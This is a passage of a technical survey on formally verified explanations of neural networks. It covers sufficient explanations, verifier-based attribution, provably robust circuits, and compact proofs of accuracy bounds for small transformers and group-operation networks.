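there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

This set must also be minimal, meaning that changing only some of its features could not alter the output. For the successful applicant, {income} and {savings} are each a contrastive explanation, because a low enough rating on either one leads to refusal.

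Both definitions cover the whole range of each feature. For an image, that includes pure noise, so many researchers limit the claim to inputs near the original. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) calls the result a distance-restricted explanation. It guarantees the class only for inputs *x* that match *v* on *X* and lie within distance ε of *v* (‖x − v‖ ≤ ε).

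The choice of range can change the explanation completely, as a small network from the same survey shows. Its three features each range from 0 to 4, and it has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃).

It returns class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the class is 1. The set {x₁, x₃} is a minimal sufficient explanation over the whole range. With x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, the second unit receives x₂ − 4, which is never positive. Fixing only x₁ or only x₃ is not enough, since (1, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3) both belong to class 2.

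If each feature can move by at most 1 from its original value, then −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at most 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, so the class is always 1 and no feature has to stay fixed. The minimal sufficient explanation is therefore the empty set. This proves that the network is stable near the input, but it doesn't show which features matter further away.

An explanation that fixes features at exact values also covers very few inputs. Kolárik and colleagues therefore allow explanations that are ranges or formulas. In the small network, "x₁ is at least 1 and x₃ is at least 3" guarantees class 1 and covers about 19% of the possible inputs. The formula x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 also guarantees class 1 and covers half of the possible inputs. Their tool, SpEXplAIn, finds such formulas by Craig interpolation, which uses a proof to extract a weaker condition on the input that is still enough for the conclusion. The formulas can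 be hard to read when the network has many features.

### What a verifier returns

Continuous features have infinitely many possible values, so nobody can check these definitions by running the model on every input. A verifier checks them by reasoning about the network's equations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a verifier that takes a network, a condition on the input and a condition that describes an unwanted output. The verifier returns "No" if any input that meets the first condition produces an unwanted output, and "Yes" if none does.

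To test whether a set *X* is sufficient, the user fixes the features in *X* at their original values and names every class except *c* as unwanted. A "yes" answer then proves that *X* is sufficient. A "no" answer means there is a counterexample, an input that matches *v* on *X* but belongs to another class.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev work through a network with two yes-or-no inputs. It computes t = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and outputs 1 if *t* is positive, so it outputs 1 when either input is 1. A solver can't work with the maximum directly, so they replace it with the equation

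x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s,

where *t* and *s* are not negative and at least one of them is 0. For the input (1, 0) the output is 1. To test {x₁}, the solver sets x₁ = 1 and looks for an output of 0, which requires t = 0. The equation becomes x₂ + 0.5 = −s. This has no solution, because the left side is at least 0.5 and the right side is at most 0, so {x₁} is sufficient. To test {x₂}, the solver sets x₂ = 0 and finds a solution with x₁ = 0, t = 0 and s = 0.5. That is a counterexample, so {x₂} is not sufficient.

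In principle, a verifier can always settle such a query for a network built from sums and maximums like these, but the time needed can grow very quickly with the network's size. Practical verifiers therefore use loose bounds and stop at a time limit, so the result may be "unknown".

### The deletion algorithm and a fault it can hide

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use a deletion algorithm to find a minimal sufficient explanation. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed. For each feature in turn, it uses the verifier to check whether the other features still in the set would guarantee the output if this one could vary. If they would, the algorithm permanently removes the feature from the set; otherwise, it keeps it.

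The algorithm needs only one pass, with one query per feature, because fixing more features never invalidates a guarantee. A feature that was necessary in a larger set therefore remains necessary after the algorithm removes others. If a query returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps that feature, so the explanation is still sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

Suppose a diagnostic model follows the rule "ill if (shadow and fever) or watermark", and a patient has all three. The outcome depends on the order in which the algorithm considers the features:

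| Order | First query | Second query | Third query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, fever, watermark | Shadow can vary: always ill, so drop it | Fever can vary: always ill, so drop it | Watermark can vary: may be healthy, so keep it | {watermark} |
| Watermark, shadow, fever | Watermark can vary: always ill, so drop it | Shadow can vary: may be healthy, so keep it | Fever can vary: may be healthy, so keep it | {shadow, fever} |

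There are six possible orders. The two that begin with the watermark return {shadow, fever}, and the other four return {watermark}.

Both results are correct and minimal. A reviewer who receives {watermark} has proof that the model calls every patient with the mark ill, including those with no symptoms, which is enough to reject it. A reviewer who receives {shadow, fever} sees the reasons a doctor would give and may well approve the same model. A developer who thinks the corner of the film is irrelevant might sensibly have the algorithm try to drop it first, which would hide the fault every time.

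The second reviewer misreads the explanation. The proof shows that a shadow and a fever are enough for the model to return "ill", but something else might also be enough. One sufficient explanation can therefore justify rejecting a model but not approving it.

One remedy is to compute all the explanations. The patient has two contrastive explanations, {watermark, shadow} and {watermark, fever}, because the output changes only if the watermark and at least one symptom disappear. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a theorem that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection contains at least one member of every set in it. Here the minimal hitting sets are {watermark} and {shadow, fever}, so these are the patient's minimal sufficient explanations. Programs use the theorem to list explanations of both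 kinds.

Either contrastive explanation would have revealed the watermark here, but this isn't true for every rule. If the model followed "ill if fever and (shadow or watermark)", the contrastive explanations would be {fever} and {shadow, watermark}, and someone who saw only the first would not see the watermark. Even a complete list of explanations covers only one patient. Under the original rule, a patient with a shadow and a fever but no watermark has one sufficient explanation, {shadow, fever}, and two contrastive ones, {shadow} and {fever}, none of which includes the watermark.

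The other remedy is to check directly whether two patients who differ only in the watermark can receive different diagnoses. A user can give the verifier two copies of the model with the same shadow and fever inputs but separate inputs for the mark, and specify disagreement between the copies as the unwanted output. The verifier would find a patient with no symptoms, whom the model classifies as ill with the mark and healthy without it. The query has to cover all patients. If it covered only the patient with all three features, it would miss the mark's effect, because the shadow and the fever would still produce "ill" without the mark.

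If the verifier found no such pair, that would prove the mark never affects the diagnosis within the range of the query, which no number of test films could show. But as with test films, someone must first suspect that the mark matters. With real images, the user must also specify where a mark could appear and what it could look like.

### EVA: bounds instead of samples

Sufficient explanations don't score features, so they can't show which of two features matters more. In *Don't Lie to Me!* (2023), Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues used a verifier to produce a feature attribution. They point out that LIME would need more than 10¹⁹ samples to try every way of switching 64 segments of an image on or off. Their method, EVA, instead computes bounds that cover a whole set of changes at once.

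EVA starts from how close the permitted changes can come to altering the prediction. Write *B* for the set of all changes of size at most ε, *c* for the predicted class and f_c for the model's output for that class. The adversarial overlap is the largest amount by which another class can exceed *c*:

AO(x, B) = max [f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ)], over all changes δ in B and all classes c′ other than c.

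Computing this exactly would take too long, so EVA takes the highest output that the verifier can't rule out for any other class and subtracts the lowest it can't rule out for *c*. The result, written here as U(x, B), is never smaller than the true overlap. EVA then repeats the calculation with a group of pixels *u* held at their original values, and the score of the group is the difference:

EVA(x, u) = U(x, B) − U(x, Bᵤ),

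where Bᵤ contains only the changes that leave *u* alone.

Suppose a picture shows a dog and the only other class is "cat". When every pixel can change, the verifier proves that the dog output is at least 2 and the cat output at most 6, so *U* is 4. When the dog's head stays fixed, the dog output is at least 5 and the cat output at most 4, so *U* is −1. The head scores 4 − (−1) = 5. The negative *U* proves that no change of the permitted size outside the head can turn the answer into "cat", so the head is a sufficient explanation within that distance.

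The score of 5 has no such guarantee, because it is the difference between two upper bounds, and the verifier may have overestimated one overlap more than the other. If the true overlaps were 1 and −2, the true drop would be 3. So although EVA is guaranteed to cover every permitted change, it may still rank the pixels wrongly.

The experiments suggest that loose bounds harm the ranking. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Fel and colleagues compared several ways of computing the bounds. They measured μFidelity, the correlation between the scores of altered regions and the change in output. μFidelity was 0.222 with the loosest bounds, which averaged 4.58, and 0.428 with the tightest, which averaged 1.55.

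They also compared EVA with other methods on 500 images per task. On MNIST, EVA was best on three of four measures. One of these was deletion, which tracks how much of the model's output remains as the top-ranked pixels are altered. EVA scored 0.089 and the next best method 0.185, where lower is better. On the fourth measure, which uses a particular search for damaging changes, EVA came second to a method that builds its explanations with the same search. That method took 335 seconds for all 500 digits, and EVA took 1.29. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, EVA was best on deletion and μFidelity.

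For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, calculating the bounds through the whole network required too much computing power. Fel and colleagues instead sampled random changes to estimate the range of values at the second-to-last layer, and applied the verifier only from there. Sampling can miss the extremes, so the estimated ranges may be too narrow, and this version of EVA therefore has no guarantee. It still had the best score on one of the four measures, but that evidence comes from the same kind of test that supports approximate explanations.

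### Proofs against one dangerous mistake

A sufficient explanation guarantees that the prediction won't change to any other class, but some misclassifications are much worse than others. Misreading a stop sign as "60 kph" is more dangerous for a car than misreading it as "no passing". In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) let the user specify which misclassification to guard against.

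Their method, ViTaX, first ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a switch from the correct class *y* to the dangerous class *t*. It then looks for the longest run of top-ranked pixels, *A*, for which a verifier can prove that

the lowest possible output for y is greater than the highest possible output for t

when every pixel in *A* changes by up to ε and all the others stay the same. ViTaX finds *A* by binary search. In their example with 16 features, the proof fails for the top 16 and the top 8 but succeeds for the top 4. It then fails for 6 and succeeds for 5, so *A* is the top five. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels, whereas the deletion algorithm needs one query for each.

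Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on handwritten digits and letters, traffic signs, and an aircraft taxiing task, and report over 30% higher fidelity than existing methods. But the guarantee is nearly the reverse of a sufficient explanation, because the pixels in the explanation vary and the rest stay fixed. It ensures that slight changes to these pixels will not make the model score "60 kph" above "stop". The model might still score "no passing" above "stop", or fail when other pixels change as well. A reviewer therefore learns how robust one prediction is to one specific error, but not which pixels the prediction depends on.

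### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan applied the same kind of verifier to circuits. To run a circuit alone, researchers must set the values in the rest of the network, which is called patching. They commonly set these values all to zero, or to their averages over some training data, and then compare the circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs. A match on those inputs doesn't show that the two would still match after a slight change.

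Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees. Write f_G for the full network, f_C for the circuit and δ for the largest difference allowed between their outputs. A circuit is input-robust if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within distance ε of the chosen inputs,

with the rest of the network patched with constant values. A circuit is patching-robust if

|f_C(x, with the rest set to α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every chosen input x and every α,

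where α stands for any set of values that the rest of the network can produce on inputs from a given region. In the first guarantee the input varies, and in the second it is the rest of the network that varies. To check either one, they join the circuit to a copy of the full network and give the verifier the pair as a single network, with a difference above δ as the unwanted output.

Their main algorithm is the deletion algorithm applied to parts of the network instead of features. It works from the last layer back to the first and removes a part whenever the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee.

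There is a complication that does not arise with features. Fixing another feature never destroys a guarantee, but adding a part to a circuit can. Take a network with three units that computes

max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x

for *x* between 0 and 1. The first two units cancel, so the output is *x*, and the third unit alone would be a perfect circuit. But if the algorithm removes only one unit and patches it with zero, the output becomes 0 or 2x. It therefore removes nothing and returns the whole network, which is faithful but not minimal.

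Hadad and colleagues prove that the algorithm does return a minimal circuit under certain conditions. The circuit must meet both guarantees at once for every combination of input and patching values, and the patching region must include the input region. Also, for any combination of values that different parts of the network produce on different inputs, there must be a single input that produces them all. The three-unit network fails this last condition because its first two units always have equal values. Larger networks may contain similar dependencies, so users can't assume the circuit is minimal. The guarantee that the circuit matches the network within δ does not depend on these conditions.

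The team tested four small networks. One classifies handwritten digits and has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. The other three classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), classify German traffic signs, or estimate control values for a taxiing aircraft. In these three, the parts are filters, which scan the image for a pattern. For each circuit, the team chose three images that the network handled correctly, all from one class if the network was a classifier. They ran the deletion algorithm once with the verifier and once with a check on only the three images. They then used the verifier to test whether the circuits from the second run were input-robust.

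| Task | Parts in the network | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits that were robust | Verified circuit: average size | Average time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Three layers of neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
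| Taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits were robust, which follows from the method, since the algorithm removes a part only after verifying that the circuit stays robust without it. It is more informative that many sampled circuits failed, even though the permitted changes were so small that a changed photograph looked almost the same as the original. The sampled circuits took less than a third of a second each to find, and the verified ones had only one to three more parts on average.

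The sampling method was a weak baseline, though, because it checked only the three original images and no altered versions of them. Testing altered images as well, or searching for the most damaging ones, would probably find more robust circuits with much less computation than a verifier needs, but without proof that they are robust.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a match. The main experiments compared only the output for the correct class, so a circuit could meet the guarantee and still have a different top class from the full network. When the team instead required the circuit to keep at least half of the network's margin between the top class and the runner-up, 73.0% of the sampled digit circuits were robust, up from 19.2%.

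A larger region makes the guarantee stronger but the explanation longer. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.005, the average verified circuit had 14.5 neurons. At 0.05 it had 28.8, most of the network, so it explained little.

Patching gave similar results. Between 33.3% and 63.3% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were patching-robust, depending on the task and the method. For digits, the verified circuits were also smaller, with a mean of 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for circuits found with zeros and 19.2 for those found with averages. For photographs, 31% of the checks on the unverified circuits ran out of time, and the percentages exclude them.

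These guarantees cover only the chosen images and small changes to them. If a reviewer at hospital A chose three films that all carried the watermark, no permitted change would be large enough to remove it, so the proved circuit would describe how the model handles those films but not how it handles films at hospital B. The proof also does not show what any part of the circuit detects, which remains a matter of interpretation unless someone turns it into a query.

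A guarantee about circuits need not concern faithfulness at all. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness, which is that a few changes to the example inputs can lead a search method to a different circuit. They repeatedly delete random examples, run the search again, and count how often each part appears in the circuit. A part is in if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs and out if it is missing from more than τ, and otherwise the method abstains. If each example has probability *p* of deletion, the decisions about parts that are in or out stay the same for up to

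r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, *r* is 5. The theorem holds with a stated level of confidence, because a finite number of runs can only estimate how often a part appears.

Anani and colleagues applied this to image networks and to the language model GPT-2. Their circuits had up to 80% fewer parts and up to 56% higher accuracy than those the same search methods found without certification. The theorem guarantees only stability. A search method that returned the same circuit for every set of examples would be perfectly stable but could still be wrong about the model. If every example film carried the watermark, replacing five of them would leave most of the marks in place, and a circuit that detected the mark could pass as a stable circuit for pneumonia.

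## The view that an explanation should yield a proof of performance

The theorems about sufficient explanations and circuits concern what a model computes, not whether its answers are right. A proved circuit for the watermark model would accurately describe a bad model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues propose working out the algorithm that a network runs internally, then using that description to prove that the network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of inputs.

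A proof of a model's performance also tests the explanation it is based on. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that any rigorous knowledge of how a model works should yield a guarantee about its performance. Someone who knows how a network gets its answers should be able to prove that most of them are right without running it on every input.

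### From an explanation to an accuracy bound

The symbol α(M) denotes the true accuracy of a model *M*. If the possible inputs are finite, anyone can prove the exact value by brute force, running the model on all of them. This takes no understanding of the model, but it soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and one that reads eight has about 280 trillion.

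A shorter proof has two parts. One is a program *C* that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, which people write once, that

C(M′) ≤ α(M′) for every model M′ of the same design.

Running *C* on the network then gives the accuracy bound b = C(M). The written argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of the whole proof by the number of operations that *C* performs. A program that always returned 0 would meet the condition with no computation, while the brute-force program gives a perfect bound but needs the most computation. Useful programs fall between these extremes, and researchers use the explanation to design them.

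Wu and colleagues give the explanation to the program as a separate input, π. Their soundness condition for a verifier *V* is

V(M, π) ≤ α(M) for every model M and every explanation π.

Requiring soundness for "every explanation" protects the user. If the verifier accepted π without checking it, a developer could submit an explanation that stated a false accuracy. A sound verifier therefore has to check every claim it uses against the weights.

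Suppose a developer submits the watermark model with the explanation that it detects cloudy patches in the lungs, and the verifier covers the films at hospital B. The model's accuracy there is 50%, so a sound verifier can't return more than 50%, however convincing the explanation is.

Soundness also makes it harmless to try many explanations and keep the one with the highest bound. Wu and colleagues did this because one step in their automatic search for explanations was unreliable. With a faithfulness score based on a sample of inputs, the same practice would favour explanations that happened to do well on that sample.

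This protection applies only to the inputs that the bound covers. In the studies that have produced accuracy bounds, those inputs were complete lists of number sequences or pairs, with every item equally likely, but nobody has such a list for chest X-rays.

### Assuming the worst about whatever is unexplained

No explanation accounts for every weight in a network. Researchers can test a circuit by replacing the rest of the network with zeros or averages, which they call ablation. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimal ablation, which gives the unexplained parts whichever of their possible values would harm accuracy most. If the answer would still be right, it must be right in the real network, where the values can't be worse.

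Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer ahead of every other answer by 5 points. If the unexplained part can change this lead by at most 2 points, the lead is at least 3 and the answer must be right. If it can change the lead by up to 6 points, the proof can't count this input as correct, even if the actual change is only 1 point. Ordinary ablation might not distinguish these cases, because the unexplained part could average zero in both and leave a lead of 5.

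Working out the worst case for every input would take as long as brute force. The proofs therefore group inputs and check one worst case per group. Larger groups mean fewer checks but looser bounds, because a single bad combination can disqualify a whole group.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

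These networks have a single attention head, which forms a weighted average of information about the four numbers. According to the explanation, the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to the output. Across the networks, a number gets on average about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller. For the input 30, 30, 30, 31, this ratio gives the 31 about 53% of the weight, which is more than the roughly 47% that the three 30s get together.

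Other measurements supported the explanation. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero only changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the order of the numbers hardly matters. The copying step was clearly reliable for all numbers above about 6, and the largest of four random numbers falls below that in only about 0.01% of inputs.

The team then wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The table shows some of the results.

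| Proof | What it checks | Average accuracy bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Cubic | Inputs with at most three different numbers | 0.953 | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | The worst case for groups of those inputs | 0.702 | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | The same | 0.349 | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic, with simplified attention | The same, with an approximate attention calculation | 0.316 | 2²¹ |

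The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces an average. For example, if the network is right on 10, 10, 40, 30 and on 20, 20, 40, 30, it is also right on 10, 20, 40, 30, because the effect of mixing 10 and 20 lies between the effects of using either alone. More precisely, the proof counts an input as correct if the network is correct on all the simpler inputs that have the same largest number and the same last number, use only numbers from the original, and contain at most three different values. The number of cases then grows with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power. The bound falls to 0.953 because the proof assumes the worst possible order and does not count an input as correct if the network might fail on any of the simpler ones.

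If the other numbers are far enough below the largest, the explanation implies that they get very little weight. The sub-cubic proof therefore treats them as a group instead of examining each possible third number separately, and it assumes the worst case for what the head copies from them.

Much of the remaining accuracy depends on a trick for adding worst cases. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts, *f* and *g*. Both depend on the largest number, *y*, and *g* also varies slightly with another number. When *y* is 40, *f* is 10 and *g* is between −1 and 1. When *y* is 50, *f* is 0 and *g* is between 9 and 11. So the lead is never below 9. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets a lower bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, because it combines the *f* for 50 with the *g* for 40. If the proof first moves the average of *g* for each *y* into *f*, then *f* becomes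 10 in both cases and *g* is at worst −1, which gives a bound of 9, the true minimum.

The trick works because the explanation shows which parts of the network barely change when particular numbers change. The trick raised the average sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702 without any change to the description of the algorithm. A low bound can therefore result from a clumsy proof as well as a poor explanation.

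The team also counted the numbers that each proof leaves unexplained. The brute-force proof leaves 2³⁰, one score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic proof about 2¹³. So shorter proofs tended to require a more complete description of the network. But the proofs did not lead the team to qualitatively new insights about how the networks work.

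### Faithfulness and the tightness of the bound

If the bound measures faithfulness, more faithful explanations should give tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Gross and colleagues could test this because the same simplification fitted some networks better than others.

Each network's attention calculation includes a 64-by-64 table of how strongly the head weights each number, with one row for each possible last number. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace this table with a single pattern, scaled differently for each row. The ratio of the table's first singular value to its second measures how far the main pattern outweighs the next one, so a higher ratio means the simplification is more faithful. The average ratio was about 620.

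Networks with higher ratios tended to get tighter bounds from the same type of proof. For the type with the clearest trend, the fitted line was

b / α = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio.

It predicts that a proof will certify 54% of a network's true accuracy at a ratio of 500 and 60% at a ratio of 800. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks.

This is limited support. The link is partly built into the method, since a smaller unexplained remainder can cause less error in the worst case. Most of the variation came from something else, so a lower value for the bound does not by itself show that this simplification was less faithful. When the team simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case errors compounded until the bound was trivial.

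A bound also means little unless we know how much computation it took, since brute force always gives a perfect one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore consider one explanation better than another if it gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less. They consider compact proofs promising partly because the method can evaluate any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. To show why such a method is needed, they cite two published explanations of the same kind of network that contradict each other.

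### Rival explanations of networks that combine rearrangements

The two explanations concern networks that combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and mathematicians call the set of them S₅. Doing one rearrangement, *x*, and another, *y*, always has the same effect as some single rearrangement, written x⋆y. Wu and colleagues trained 100 small networks to identify it for all 14,400 pairs. For each possible answer *z*, a network computes the score

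f(z | x, y) = w(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where *i* runs over the 128 hidden units. The numbers lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y) are what unit *i* receives from the two inputs, uᵢ(z) is the unit's weight on answer *z*, and w(z) is a fixed term. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. A year later, Stander and colleagues proposed that the networks work by elimination instead. On their account, each unit has a set of rearrangements, such as the 24 that move the first object to third place. The unit stays near zero if the correct answer is in its set. Otherwise it switches on and raises the scores of the answers outside the set. The correct answer therefore gains every time a unit switches on, while a wrong answer misses some of the gains. These sets are called cosets,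 so this is the coset explanation.

Wu and colleagues found gaps in both accounts. The matrix account treats the step max(0, …) as a black box. The coset account does not explain how strongly a unit switches on, how its weights differ among the answers it favours, or what the fixed term does.

Their own explanation fills in more of the structure. The hidden units form families, and each family has a set of vectors that every rearrangement merely shuffles. In the main example there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The family needs units for every ordered pair of these vectors, which makes 25 pairs. If all the pairs are present and equally weighted, and the units share one further vector, the scores have a symmetry:

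f(z | x, y) = f(x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹ | e, e).

Here x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *x*, and *e* leaves everything in place. The expression x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹ equals *e* only when *z* is the correct answer. If a network has this symmetry and gets one pair right, it gets all 14,400 right by the same margin. A proof can then use one run of the network instead of the 14,400 that brute force requires.

Real networks have the symmetry only approximately, so the verifier has to allow for the difference. It works in four steps:

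1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network, f̃, that follows the described algorithm exactly.
2. For each pair, it finds a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one.
3. For each pair, it finds an upper bound on the error, which is how much of that margin the real network could lose. The error is the largest difference between f̃ and *f* on any wrong answer, plus f̃(x⋆y) − f(x⋆y) for the correct one.
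4. It counts the pairs whose margin is larger than the error. Their share of all pairs is the accuracy bound.

Suppose that, for one pair, the idealised network gives the correct answer a score of 10 and the best wrong answer 4, a margin of 6. The verifier proves that the real network scores the correct answer at most 2 lower than the idealised network does, and that the two networks' scores for each wrong answer differ by at most 1.5. The correct answer therefore scores at least 8 in the real network, and every wrong answer at most 5.5. The pair counts because the total error, at most 3.5, is smaller than the margin.

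For another pair, the two limits are 3 and 4, so the combined error could be as large as 7. The correct answer might then score only 7 and a wrong one 8. The verifier can't count this pair, even if the real scores are 9.5 and 4.2. If 11,520 of the 14,400 pairs pass, the verifier has proved that the network is at least 80% accurate.

Wu and colleagues wrote one verifier for the coset explanation and another for their own. The coset verifier gave a bound of 0% for every network, because its idealised networks favoured the correct answers by a margin smaller than the possible error. The verifier for the new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. These times do not include the search for the explanation.

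About half of the networks got a bound near 100%, and most of the rest got 0%. When the team examined the failures, they found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation. Some lacked units for some of the 25 pairs, and in others the vector that the units should have shared varied from unit to unit. The 55 networks with neither fault got an average bound of 91.7%. This accounts for almost all of the overall average, so the other 45 must have averaged close to zero.

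The 91.7% figure needs some care, because the team identified the two faults by looking at networks on which the verifier had failed. The verifier also checks for these conditions itself, so networks that break them unsurprisingly get low bounds. The more informative result is that a proof usually succeeded when the conditions held, though it sometimes fell short even then, since only 45 of the 100 networks got a bound of at least 95%.

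The explanation covered fewer networks on some other tasks. One or both faults appeared in 48% of networks trained on rearrangements of four objects, and in 78% of those trained on a set of 60 rearrangements of five. The team also tried two methods of bounding the networks' loss, which depends on their confidence in the right answers, but neither gave a meaningful bound. A proof that works for one standard of performance may therefore not extend to another.

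### Why causal interventions missed the gaps

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation with causal interventions, in which researchers change something inside a network and check whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. The results matched their predictions.

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add two numbers modulo 53, which means that the count returns to 0 after 52. The coset explanation can't be true of these networks. Cosets come from smaller groups inside the main one, and because 53 is a prime number, this group contains only trivial ones. The interventions nevertheless had much the same effects:

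| Intervention | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 | Accuracy, S₅ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the first input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 99.69% | 100% |
| Replace max(0, v) with the absolute value of v | 99.88% | 100% |

The predictions were correct, but other algorithms lead to the same predictions. Swapping the input weights will harm almost any network that has learned different weights for its two inputs, whatever it does with them afterwards. The effect of replacing max(0, *v*) with the absolute value has an equally general explanation. max(0, *v*) is half of *v* plus half of its absolute value, and the halves of *v* cancel out across the units, so the replacement roughly doubles the useful signal.

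Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. An explanation passes an intervention test if the few predictions someone chose to check are correct. A compact proof is a stricter test because it must also cover everything the explanation leaves open. The verifier for the coset explanation had to assume the worst case for all the weights the explanation did not determine, which left no margin.

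### What a bound of zero means

The S₅ networks in the comparison had an average accuracy of 100% by brute force. If a user required 95%, the new verifier would pass only 45 of the 100 networks. A bound above the required accuracy shows that a network performs on the inputs in question, but a bound below it does not show that the network fails.

A bound of zero might mean that the network is bad, that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that the proof is too pessimistic. A bound of zero led Wu and colleagues to discover that they did not understand the networks with missing pairs. The coset explanation also got a bound of zero, although much of it was true. The units' input weights do follow cosets, as the new explanation implies they should.

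Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary. To improve its bound, they trained networks without the fixed term w(z), which the coset explanation does not mention, but the bound was still zero. There is no formal rule for turning a description in words into a verifier. Someone else might find a better translation, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against an explanation.

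A high bound proves that the network performs well, but it supports only those claims in the explanation that the verifier uses. For example, a researcher might add that one family of units "recognises" a certain kind of rearrangement. If the verifier does not use this claim, the bound will be the same whether the claim is true or false.

The experiments also did not test whether a verifier can separate good networks from bad ones, since none of the 100 networks were bad. The soundness theorem guarantees that the verifier would never pass a bad network. How often it passes good ones has to be measured, and depends on the task and on how well people understand the networks. Brute force took about two seconds in these cases, and running a random sample of pairs would have estimated the accuracy even faster, so the proofs tested the method but were not a practical way to check these networks.

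### Modular addition and the missing middle layer

A proof must cover every part of the calculation, so it can reveal a part that earlier explanations skipped. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 59. Other researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the network's 512-unit middle layer, but they had confirmed what the layer does only by brute force, running it on all possible inputs.

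The network represents numbers as waves with a handful of frequencies, *k*. The middle layer receives a wave that depends on k(a + b)/2 and has to produce one with twice the frequency. Yip and colleagues found that its units approximate an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Here *c* is a possible answer, and the right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum. An integral is the area under a curve, which one can approximate with narrow rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle. Its input weights determine the position φᵢ at which it samples the curve, and its overall strength determines the rectangle's width. In keeping with the formula, the angle in a unit's output weights was almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights.

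With this description, the team can bound the layer's error without running it on every pair. They first set aside a linear part of the calculation, which is easy to handle exactly. The slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2, so at any point under a rectangle, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the horizontal distance to φᵢ. Adding up these differences across the rectangles gives a bound that is the same for every *a*, *b* and *c*. The work of computing it grows with the number of units rather than the number of possible sums.

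The bounds were valid but loose. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral. The actual error, which the team measured by brute force, was 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to what they don't yet understand about how the network spaces its rectangles. Some are too close together and others too far apart, and these errors partly cancel, but the team found no quick way to account for the cancellation.

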